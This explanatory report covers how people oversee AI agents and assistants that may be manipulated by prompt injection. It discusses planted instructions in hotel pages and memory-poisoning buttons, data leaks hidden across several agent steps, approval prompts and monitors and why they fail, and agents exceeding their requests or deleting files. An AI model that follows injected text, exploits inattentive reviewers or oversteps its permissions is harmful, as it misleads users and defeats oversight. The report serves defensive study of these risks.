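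Both answer sheets included a note that the sixth problem wasn't on the visible page, so an attentive teacher would have caught it. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so the results show that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is. An extra algebra problem is easy to spot in a list of answers, but an extra reason to prefer one hotel is hard to spot unless the assistant says where it came from.

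### Do people notice?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested whether people notice when a manipulated assistant misleads them. They recruited 303 participants online and gave each one three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering a question with cited sources or picking the best transport for a trip. Every task contained an attack, but the researchers didn't tell participants beforehand that the study was about security. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything in the output had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

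Each participant received one of three warnings. The detection rate was 8.6% with a notice at the start of the session, 20.0% with a reminder beside every response, and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work and required an acknowledgement. Far fewer participants could correctly describe the attack; with the opening notice, only 2.7% did. Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants had said that they often check an AI system's output.

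The paper describes the 8.6% as a share of participants, but its totals fit only if the figure is a share of tasks, about 47 out of 549. Of the 303 participants, 85 noticed an attack. The paper also gives two different sets of sizes for the three groups, 101, 103 and 99 people in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. Only the second set reproduces its overall detection rate of 14.1%. Every task included an attack, so the study can't show how often people would call an honest answer unusual, and an alert probably makes them more likely to do so. The alert appeared only when the output was suspicious, which a real product would first have to detect.

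Even so, people missed at least three quarters of the attacks with every type of warning. Li and colleagues explain that people who have given an assistant a job ask whether it is done, rather than whether the answer is safe, as they would with an unexpected email from a stranger. The traveller wants a quiet hotel with breakfast at the right price, so an answer that names one seems to complete the job. The attacker no longer has to persuade the traveller directly, because the recommendation comes from an assistant that the traveller chose to use.

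Some participants' comments support this explanation. One said they missed the risk alerts because they were concentrating on solving problems. But the study had no comparison group that received the same false information from a stranger, so it didn't test how much of the effect comes from delegation. Boredom with an online study could also cause some of the inattention.

The interrupting alert helped most where checking was easy. In the search task, where the assistant invented its citations, detection rose from 9.8% with the opening notice to 50% with the alert. In the travel task, where a manipulated tool overstated a competitor's fare, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. The alert figures probably come from about 20 people per task. The difference still makes sense, because a reader can look up a citation in a minute, while checking a fare comparison means redoing much of the work. The travel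 task has a similar effect to the hotel example, but the false information came from a tool's description, not a web page.

People who saw the stronger warnings but still missed the attack often trusted the assistant more afterward, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-made product. Technical expertise didn't help. With the opening notice, IT professionals noticed something in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for other participants. Li and colleagues conclude that expertise can make people more vulnerable, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

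### Where the manual category breaks down

Several of the nine tasks were not strictly manual, since the assistant could, for example, send an email by itself. Everyday chat products are also only partly manual. A chat assistant that searches the web may read twenty pages where the traveller would have read five, and the traveller may never open any of them. The experiments by Caville and Chen and their colleagues concern this intermediate case, so some caution is needed in applying their results to a traveller who chooses five pages and pastes them in.

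Even an assistant that only writes answers can send data out before the user clicks anything, if the chat product loads outside content automatically. When an image or link preview loads as soon as it appears in an answer, the user's device or the company's server sends a request to another site, and that request can include private text from the conversation. Developers can prevent this by not loading outside content automatically, or by loading it only from approved sites.

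Even when a person does all the acting, an assistant's memory can carry a planted instruction into later conversations. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites that open the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such requests from 31 companies, all of them real businesses rather than criminal groups. The text arrives as the user's own message, so labels that mark web page text as separate from the user's words offer no protection. If the assistant stores the instruction, a click in March could affect a hotel recommendation in June, even if the traveller has pasted in only pages with no planted instructions. Microsoft did not measure how many assistants gave slanted answers as a result, but it reports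 that success varied between products and over time.

The manual workflow also depends on the person deciding what to do. Someone who copies commands from a chat and runs them without reading them is carrying out the model's choices, and may be checking less than someone who reads a permission prompt before approving it.

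## What can a person catch when asked to approve an agent's action?

In the semi-automatic workflow, the traveller can refuse a harmful action before it happens. People read permission prompts less carefully as they answer more of them, but even a traveller who reads every prompt carefully can approve a harmful action, because the evidence that it is harmful may not appear in the prompt.

### What the prompt shows and omits

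A permission prompt usually names the next action and offers a few answers. On some sites, Anthropic's browser extension asks before every action, and the user can allow that one action, save an allow-rule for the site, or decline. An allow-rule doesn't cover sensitive steps such as granting an authorization. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, a help page for a browser agent, lists booking travel accommodation among the agent's uses. The agent is meant to ask before it submits a form or sends a message, and it may hand the task back to the user to finalise a payment. In that case, the traveller would approve the hotel's booking form and type in the card number.

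Prompts also differ in how much they show about the action. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that software show the user a tool call's inputs before making the call, to avoid leaking data. For an email, the inputs would be the recipient, the text and any attachments. They don't include the steps that led to the call, which some products show separately. Chrome's agent, for example, keeps a work log that the user can follow (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

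Sometimes no approval prompt appears. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. They found no way to approve or deny actions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser. The agent opened Gmail without asking, although the ordinary chat mode required permission for that.

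Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, argue that a reviewer needs to know what the user allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how earlier steps connect the two. They argue that conventional approval prompts give only part of the second and omit the other two. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners judged a request by its scope, its risk and whether it fitted the task, but were less clear about what the agent did out of view. They could therefore approve a plausible next step that came from an injected instruction.

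### Violations in one action and across several

Hossain and colleagues distinguish two kinds of violation. A reviewer can see a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, from the proposed action and its inputs. To see a cumulative violation, the reviewer must relate the action to earlier steps.

In their example of a cumulative violation, an agent reconciles supplier invoices and may send an outside auditor only the totals. An instruction injected into a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a report file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the tool is permitted and the file name is ordinary. The approval prompt shows only the file's name, so a reviewer would have to open the file to see the rows.

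Formally, the verdict on an action is V(P, S, a), where P is the user's policy, S is the recorded state after all earlier steps, and a is the proposed action with its actual inputs. P and a are enough to recognise a local violation, but recognising a cumulative one also requires S. S includes each file's lineage, which records what the file came from. If an agent makes a new file z′ from the inputs z₁ to zₖ, then L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ), so the new file's lineage includes the lineage of every input. A file of totals therefore has the raw rows in its lineage, so the system must also check how the agent derived the file. The verdict can be "allowed", "violation" or, when the record has gaps, "unknown".

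In the hotel booking, a local violation would be a request to send the traveller's card number to an address that belongs to none of the five hotels, or to reserve a room above the price limit. A traveller who reads the recipient and the amount has enough information to refuse.

As an example of a cumulative violation, suppose the traveller has told the agent to give hotels only a name and the dates. After reading the injected instruction, the agent copies the traveller's phone number and card number into a file of guest details. Several steps later, it asks to send that file to the hotel it has chosen. The request looks ordinary, because the traveller expects the file to go to that hotel and hotels do ask for guest details.

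The hotel's other aim, an undeserved recommendation, is harder to catch than either of these. The agent proposes a room for the right weekend, with breakfast, under the limit, and the only problem is that another hotel was quieter. A complete log might show only five opened pages and a ranking. Lineage wouldn't help much, because the agent was supposed to use the hotel's page. The traveller would have to redo the comparison to find the fault, and unlike a traveller in the manual workflow, they may not have seen any of the five pages.

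### Four versions of the same prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing information matters. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval interfaces. Each participant decided whether to approve 12 proposed actions, six legitimate and six that violated the user's policy, which gave 960 decisions. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, with workflows of up to 12 steps.

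The first interface was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action, and the second added the exact inputs. The third also showed the user's original authorization and a full chronological log of events. The fourth arranged the same facts as the third around a statement of the action's combined effect, with links to the events behind it. In the invoice case, the statement was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the approved auditor. This was not labeled a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the authorization.

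| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 s |
| With exact inputs | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 s |
| With authorization and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 s |
| With consequence stated | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 s |

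Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. A prompt that follows the Model Context Protocol's recommendation resembles the second interface, and people using that interface still approved more than four in ten unsafe actions. The full log reduced that share further but more than doubled the time per decision compared with the conventional prompt. It also raised the average workload score from 27.3 to 44.3, where higher scores mean a more demanding task.

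It is uncertain whether stating the consequence reduces unsafe approvals further. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth interface than with the third, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The data fit a large benefit, no benefit or a slight harm. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. The evidence was somewhat better for a time saving of about five seconds per decision compared with the log.

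The statement also didn't help equally with every kind of violation. Participants approved 29 of 80 cumulative violations with the log and 22 of 80 with the consequence stated. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey such a chain. Participants also approved some local violations, 10 of 40 with the log and 7 of 40 with the statement, although the restriction and the offending action were on the same screen.

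Half of the proposals in the study were unsafe, while a traveller might go months without seeing an unsafe one. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 were unsafe and the study's rates still held. Replacing the conventional prompt with the consequence statement would then stop about 0.3 more unsafe actions per 1,000 proposals, but it would also lead to about 58 more refusals of legitimate actions and nearly five hours of extra reading. The rates would not hold exactly, since people who rarely see an attack probably refuse fewer actions of every kind. But the calculation suggests that the more detailed prompt is worth using for a payment or a message to a stranger, and hardly worth using for a click on a menu.

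The participants always saw correct consequence statements. In a real product, a monitor would have to write them from a record of the agent's tool calls, so the researchers tested such a monitor separately. It recognised 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported six as unknown. When part of the record was missing, it recognised 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69 of 80. If the monitor is wrong, a reviewer who relies on its statement could be worse off than one who reads the log. The study didn't test whether people notice a wrong statement.

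The same monitor can also block actions without asking a person. In 120 attack runs with each of two small open models, blocking every action the monitor marked as an alert or an unknown cut the number of runs with a harmful action from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. The proportional reduction in harmful runs was larger than any of the interfaces achieved with human reviewers, though the two tests used different cases and measures. It also depended on a written policy that the monitor could check, and a preference such as "a quiet hotel" is hard to write as a policy.

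### When the evidence is on the screen

Other studies confirm that people approve actions whose faults are visible. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), one group of 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied each of 18 actions in a simulated day. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The participants blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required.

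Some of the approvals were probably deliberate. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. Excluding that call, participants approved 66 of 204 excessive actions, about a third. Twelve people approved travel insurance for $12, and twelve let the agent read recent bank transactions. The decisions took under eight seconds each on average. The agent in this study overstepped without an injected instruction, but a hotel's page could lead an agent to propose similar small, useful-looking extras. Reviewers will approve more actions if they ask whether each one seems helpful than if they ask whether it was part of the request. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

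A full history doesn't ensure a correct judgement either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a browser agent that displays its plan, steps and screenshots. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts that ran to completion ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

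The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

Hossain and colleagues found the opposite for confidence, which matched people's accuracy best when the interface stated the consequence. This may be because the interface's statements came from a trusted record and were always correct, while Magentic-UI's users relied on the agent's own descriptions, which included errors. With groups of 12 and 20 people, chance could also explain the difference. A permission prompt written by the agent has the same weakness as Magentic-UI's log, because an agent already misled by an injected instruction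 may also give a misleading description of its next action.

Reviewers can also do several checks and still miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and looked over the results, but often skipped the one check that could have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Similarly, a traveller could confirm that the dates, price and cancellation terms on the booking form are correct without checking the location on a street map.

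### Supervising an agent on a manipulative page

A reviewer can also watch an agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using pages with dark patterns, designs that steer visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. Examples include a consent box ticked in advance and an optional account that looks compulsory.

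Designers normally aim dark patterns at people, using layout, emphasis, default settings and wording. An injected instruction is text aimed at the model, and it is often hidden from visitors. Someone watching the agent could spot a pre-ticked box but not text in the page's hidden markup. The cause of an agent's mistake is therefore easier for a supervisor to notice in the study than it would be with prompt injection. The mistake itself, such as an unwanted item in the cart, may be equally visible in both cases.

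The researchers built sample shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 dark patterns. They first ran six agents without supervision. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the designs and stopping to ask the user about the other five. Then 22 participants, who didn't know the study was about manipulation, each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. They watched a recording of Operator at work, which they could pause, skip or allow to continue, and allowing it to continue counted as approval.

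| Dark pattern | What the page does | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding information | Slips an extra item into the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Bad defaults | Selects an unwanted option in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | Words a choice confusingly | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure | Presses the user to share information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | Disguises relevant details | 20.0% | 33.3% |
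| Forced registration | Makes an optional account look required | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Social proof | Misleads about what other people chose | 100.0% | 90.9% |

Averaged over all 16 designs, the avoidance rate was about 72% for people alone and 85% for people supervising. In Tang and colleagues' own figures, the rate was higher with supervision in ten tasks, 100% in both conditions in four, and lower in two, although they write that supervision helped in 14. Each rate comes from only about ten to twelve people, so the drop for social proof is a difference of one person.

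Part of the improvement was probably due to Operator, not its supervisors. Supervised avoidance averaged 98% for the 11 designs that Operator had avoided by itself, so supervisors could have added little there. The five designs in the table on which Operator had stopped to ask are more informative: bad defaults, trick questions, forced disclosure, hidden information and forced registration. People avoided these in 33% of cases alone and 54% when supervising. The researchers noticed that participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it. Even so, supervisors still fell for these designs in nearly half of cases, although these were the designs where their judgement mattered most.

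Supervising narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent was doing. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. This small difference fits what they described in interviews. Several had looked only at the product the agent picked, and two had inspected only the browser tab it opened. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and some assumed it had taken the cheapest product. The screen showed the agent's plan beside its live actions, and eight people said they switched between the two and often missed actions as a result.

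They could still avoid more of the dark patterns because they often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. The study counted this as avoidance whether or not the person had spotted the trick. Stopping would likewise protect the traveller from an injected instruction if the agent's behaviour looked odd, though it would leave them without a booking. But if the agent opened the attacker's hotel page and filled in the right dates, the traveller would have no reason to stop it, and focusing on that page would make them less likely to look at the other four.

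### How much an informed reviewer adds

The best argument for asking the traveller is that they know things the agent doesn't and a web page can't change, such as their price limit, which weekend they are free and whether they have ever heard of the recipient. In Hossain's study, participants who were shown the facts let through less than half as many unsafe actions as those shown a conventional prompt. Those with the conventional prompt still stopped 45% of unsafe actions.

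The argument against approval prompts is that users often have to judge an action without the evidence they need, and are then held responsible for the result. Google tells users of its browser agent that monitoring is the most important protection and that they are responsible for what the agent does, including its mistakes. Michael and Roesner object that approval prompts can make users appear to be in control while commercial agents reduce the control they actually have. Parker treats confirmations as only one layer of protection alongside automated checks, including a separate model that reviews each proposed action without seeing the page's text.

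The evidence suggests that approval works best when the fault is in the action itself and the traveller can compare it with something they already know, such as a recipient or an amount. It works less well when the fault lies in earlier steps, unless the product reliably records those steps and connects them to the action. It adds very little protection against a slanted recommendation, because every booking detail the approval prompt could show is legitimate.

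Keeping the card number from the agent is a simpler protection than improving the approval prompt. Anthropic bars its extension from handling sensitive card data, whatever permissions the user has given, so the traveller has to enter the number personally. As in the manual workflow, the model then doesn't have the number and can't leak it, but the traveller must still check that the payment page is genuine.

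A refusal may also not end the attack, because the injected instruction stays in the context and the agent may propose another route to the same result. If each proposal independently had a 24.2% chance of approval, the best rate in Hossain's study, at least one of three would be approved 56% of the time. The true figure should be lower, because a traveller who has just refused something strange will probably look harder at the next request. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject an entire approach as well as a single action, so the traveller would not have to recognise the same attempt again in a different form.

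## Why does human review weaken with use?

People tend to check an agent's actions less closely as they approve more of them. In the approval experiments described so far, each person judged between one and two dozen actions, but someone who works with an agent every day may answer hundreds of prompts, nearly all for harmless actions. Their attention can fall within a session, and their standards can slip over months. They can also save permissions that stop the prompts from appearing, which leaves them nothing to review.

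### Attention within a session

The largest test of attention within a session comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

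Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic's automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not vary with session length.

The steep fall from 17% to 5% explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the command early, the overall rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%. More than four in five of those who saw it early approved the clearly dangerous command, before the long run of prompts could tire them.

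Part of the reason may be that the testers were working in somebody else's practice environment, with nothing of their own at risk. This gave them less reason to read a command than a programmer whose files are at risk, or a traveller whose card number is. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, but perhaps about finishing the coding task rather than checking commands.

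Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, in which case some of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Showing each tester several dangerous commands would have avoided this, but anyone who caught the first would have started looking for more.

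Automated review let 116 commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. These testers were therefore not adding a separate kind of judgement that made up for the software's mistakes. Anthropic sells the product and published the study to justify changing its default setting, which is a reason to repeat the study independently. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that automated review still missed 11% of the commands.

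The study used a coding task, and the dangerous command did not come from a web page. It tested whether people read a prompt that openly showed something dangerous. A request caused by an injected instruction can be much harder to notice, like the file of guest details in the earlier hotel example. But booking one room probably takes far fewer than 50 prompts. The traveller's attention is more likely to have weakened if they have been using the agent for other things all day.

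### Four explanations from psychology

Psychologists studied failures of attention like these long before there were AI agents. They describe several effects, each with a different cause.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning, and fell further with each repetition. If attention to permission prompts falls as quickly, that would help explain why Anthropic's testers did badly even early on, since they would already have seen several prompts that looked the same.

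In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that people's attention to warnings declined over a five-day working week but partly recovered between one day and the next. They also ran a three-week field experiment in which people installing apps on their phones became much less likely over time to heed warnings about the permissions the apps requested. Of the older research, this is probably the closest parallel to an agent's permission prompts.

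Some warnings still work despite habituation. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. But they continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a problem with a site's encryption. These warnings often appear on harmless sites that are misconfigured, so people are used to ignoring them safely. Permission prompts are an even more extreme case, because most of them don't warn of a problem at all.

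The vigilance decrement is a decline in people's ability to notice rare events during a long watch. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps. They had to press a key when it occasionally made a double step, and they missed more of these after the first half-hour. The effect applies most directly to a user who watches an agent work without having to answer anything. Prompts that require an answer break up the watch, but fifty nearly identical ones are also monotonous.

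Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has been reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, used a flight simulation in which people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. People were also supposed to catch the faults the system missed. After about 20 minutes, those whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of the missed faults than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring for faults was their only task, people were very good at catching the missed faults in both conditions.

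That last result matters for agents because people usually delegate a task so that they can do something else. A traveller who answers email while an agent books a room is in the situation where complacency appeared. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that close review defeats the aim of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

The low-prevalence effect is a tendency to miss things because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who have learned that the answer is nearly always "no" stop searching sooner. The approval experiments in which about half of the actions were harmful may therefore overstate how well people would catch harmful actions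 in daily use.

Some of those misses may happen because people press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. They had often noticed the target just after responding. Permission prompts rarely allow a correction, because the software acts as soon as the person approves. A short delay in which the user could cancel would help with accidental approvals, but not with prompts that nobody had read.

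*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) gives a rough idea of how well people catch threats when threats are common. It reports on more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them. Players missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that were also clearly dangerous.

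The rarity of threats was only one difference between the game's players and Anthropic's testers. The players knew that the game was about spotting threats, and they had no other task. Their vigilance also led to false alarms. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Still, the game's results make it unlikely that Anthropic's testers failed mainly because they didn't know what a dangerous command looks like.

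Anthropic's study can't show which of the four effects caused the decline within a session, because the time the tester has spent working, the number of identical prompts they have seen, and their experience of the agent behaving harmlessly all increase together. An experiment would have to vary these separately, for example by giving two groups the same number of prompts, one over one hour and the other over three.

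### Leniency over months

The best long record of how people treat an agent's work comes from code review. An agent submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project, and a person approves it, asks for changes or leaves comments. The reviewer judges finished work, while someone answering a permission prompt judges an action about to happen, but the tasks are similar enough to show whether people become more lenient with experience.

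In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents over about seven months. They divided the reviews into ten groups, ordered by the reviewer's experience at the time.

| Measure | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
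| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the number of comments fell by 22%. These figures compare the two ends of the range, which gives the largest possible difference. When Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each person's own reviews, approval rose by less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% stayed the same.

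Yu and colleagues found that approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests didn't get shorter, so reviewers weren't approving more just because they had less to read.

Another possibility is that the agents improved, since all four main agents received updates during 2025. If that were the whole explanation, approval should have risen with the date rather than with each reviewer's experience. Yu and colleagues fitted models for 343 of the reviewers and found that approval increased with experience for 65% of them and with the date for only 46%. This suggests that the reviewers changed, although experience and the date always rise together and are hard to separate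 with a median of 17 reviews per person.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers gave each pull request less attention as their backlog grew, even though the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That time includes waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show how long anybody spent reading.

Users of Claude Code also supervised it differently depending on their experience, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

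Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is partly right, but the two figures are not independent. Someone who reviews every action can stop the agent by refusing approval, so they have less need to interrupt. Without approval prompts, interrupting is the only way to stop it, so interruptions could rise even if the person watches less closely than before. People who reach 750 sessions are also an unusual group, because those who disliked the tool or had a bad experience with it have probably left.

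The reasons for interrupting also suggest that most of this watching was not about security. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, the most common reason, and another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stop an agent for these reasons might also notice an attack. But they have to interrupt before the harm is done, and an agent can submit a form in a second. A traveller who checks halfway through a booking can still change the hotel, but can't take back a phone number the agent has already sent.

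Human supervision was also less common on harder tasks. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some kind of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. A long task has more steps to check, and its steps are harder to judge one by one. Claude estimated these figures from the text of each request, so they may miss checks that customers carry out elsewhere.

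People notice some of this change in themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Another question is how many read requests carefully, and 47.7% said they did. Anthropic's testers were different people in a different setting, but the gap between 47.7% and 13.6% suggests that some people who think they read carefully do not. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests.

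Skill may decline along with attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automated systems erodes the critical judgement needed to supervise them. A programmer who no longer writes commands may become slower to recognise a dangerous one. This is a position paper with no new experiment, and none of the studies of approval measured skill separately from attention. If this is right, a well-rested reviewer would still do worse after a year of relying on an agent, and shorter sessions would not fix the problem.

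### Permissions that stay open

An allow-rule removes the approval prompt for the actions it covers. The user's chance of stopping such an action, which is a term in the formula for expected harm, then falls to zero unless they are watching.

The rule is dangerous because it covers more than the case the user had in mind. While comparing rooms in March, a traveller might tell an agent to stop asking for approval on a booking site. The rule still applies in June when the agent opens a listing on the same site that contains an injected instruction, even though the traveller has made no new decision. Anthropic's browser extension would still ask about some sensitive actions, as described earlier, but not about ordinary ones.

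Figures from Anthropic for Claude Code show how common broad permissions have become among programmers. They describe use as of June 2026.

| What users had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allowed any shell command | 5% |
| Allowed an interpreter, such as Python | Another 43% |
| Used the mode without prompts, or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
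| Started with prompts turned off | 25% of interactive sessions |

Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, including deleting files and sending data. An interpreter such as Python runs other programs, so a rule allowing it allows whatever those programs do. Anthropic considers such a rule essentially equivalent to allowing every command. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had in effect allowed every command. Otherwise, about half of them had.

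The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many users set up these blanket rules for convenience while they were approving actions manually. A rule written to avoid one repetitive question can therefore cover the most damaging actions the agent can take.

People without a software background seem less ready to give such permissions in advance. In Yan's study, one group set standing rules before supervising the simulated day. The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. However, they had not yet sat through weeks of prompts, after which Claude Code's users may start to find a broad rule attractive.

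Their caution didn't protect them much. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through only 15. The group saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18.0 for people who had to approve everything, but its rate of blocking excessive actions was 20.1 percentage points lower. So cutting the number of prompts is not enough by itself to make people read the rest more carefully. The session was too short to test long-term fatigue, and the groups differed in more than the number of prompts. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

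Reports of damaged files show what can happen after approval prompts stop. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. These include confirmed losses, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reported cases. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. A few cases involved both.

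A user of Cursor, a coding tool, turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a good reason to turn the protection off, but it stayed off after that reason had passed.

These counts come from published complaints, so they can't show how likely an agent is to cause damage with or without approval prompts. The 80 cases of automatic approval are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts turned off. The two figures cover different products and periods, and sessions without prompts may run longer, but the count alone doesn't prove that automatic approval is more dangerous. Prompt injection played a part in 21 of the reports, and mistakes by the model were far more common.

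How often people withdraw a saved permission is unknown. Anthropic's figures cover only existing rules, not deleted ones, though the growing share suggests that new rules outnumber deletions. People also have little reason to review their saved rules, since a working rule produces no reminder that it exists. When a Claude Code user switches to automated review, the software ignores the broadest allow-rules but keeps them in the settings file and applies them again as soon as the user switches back.

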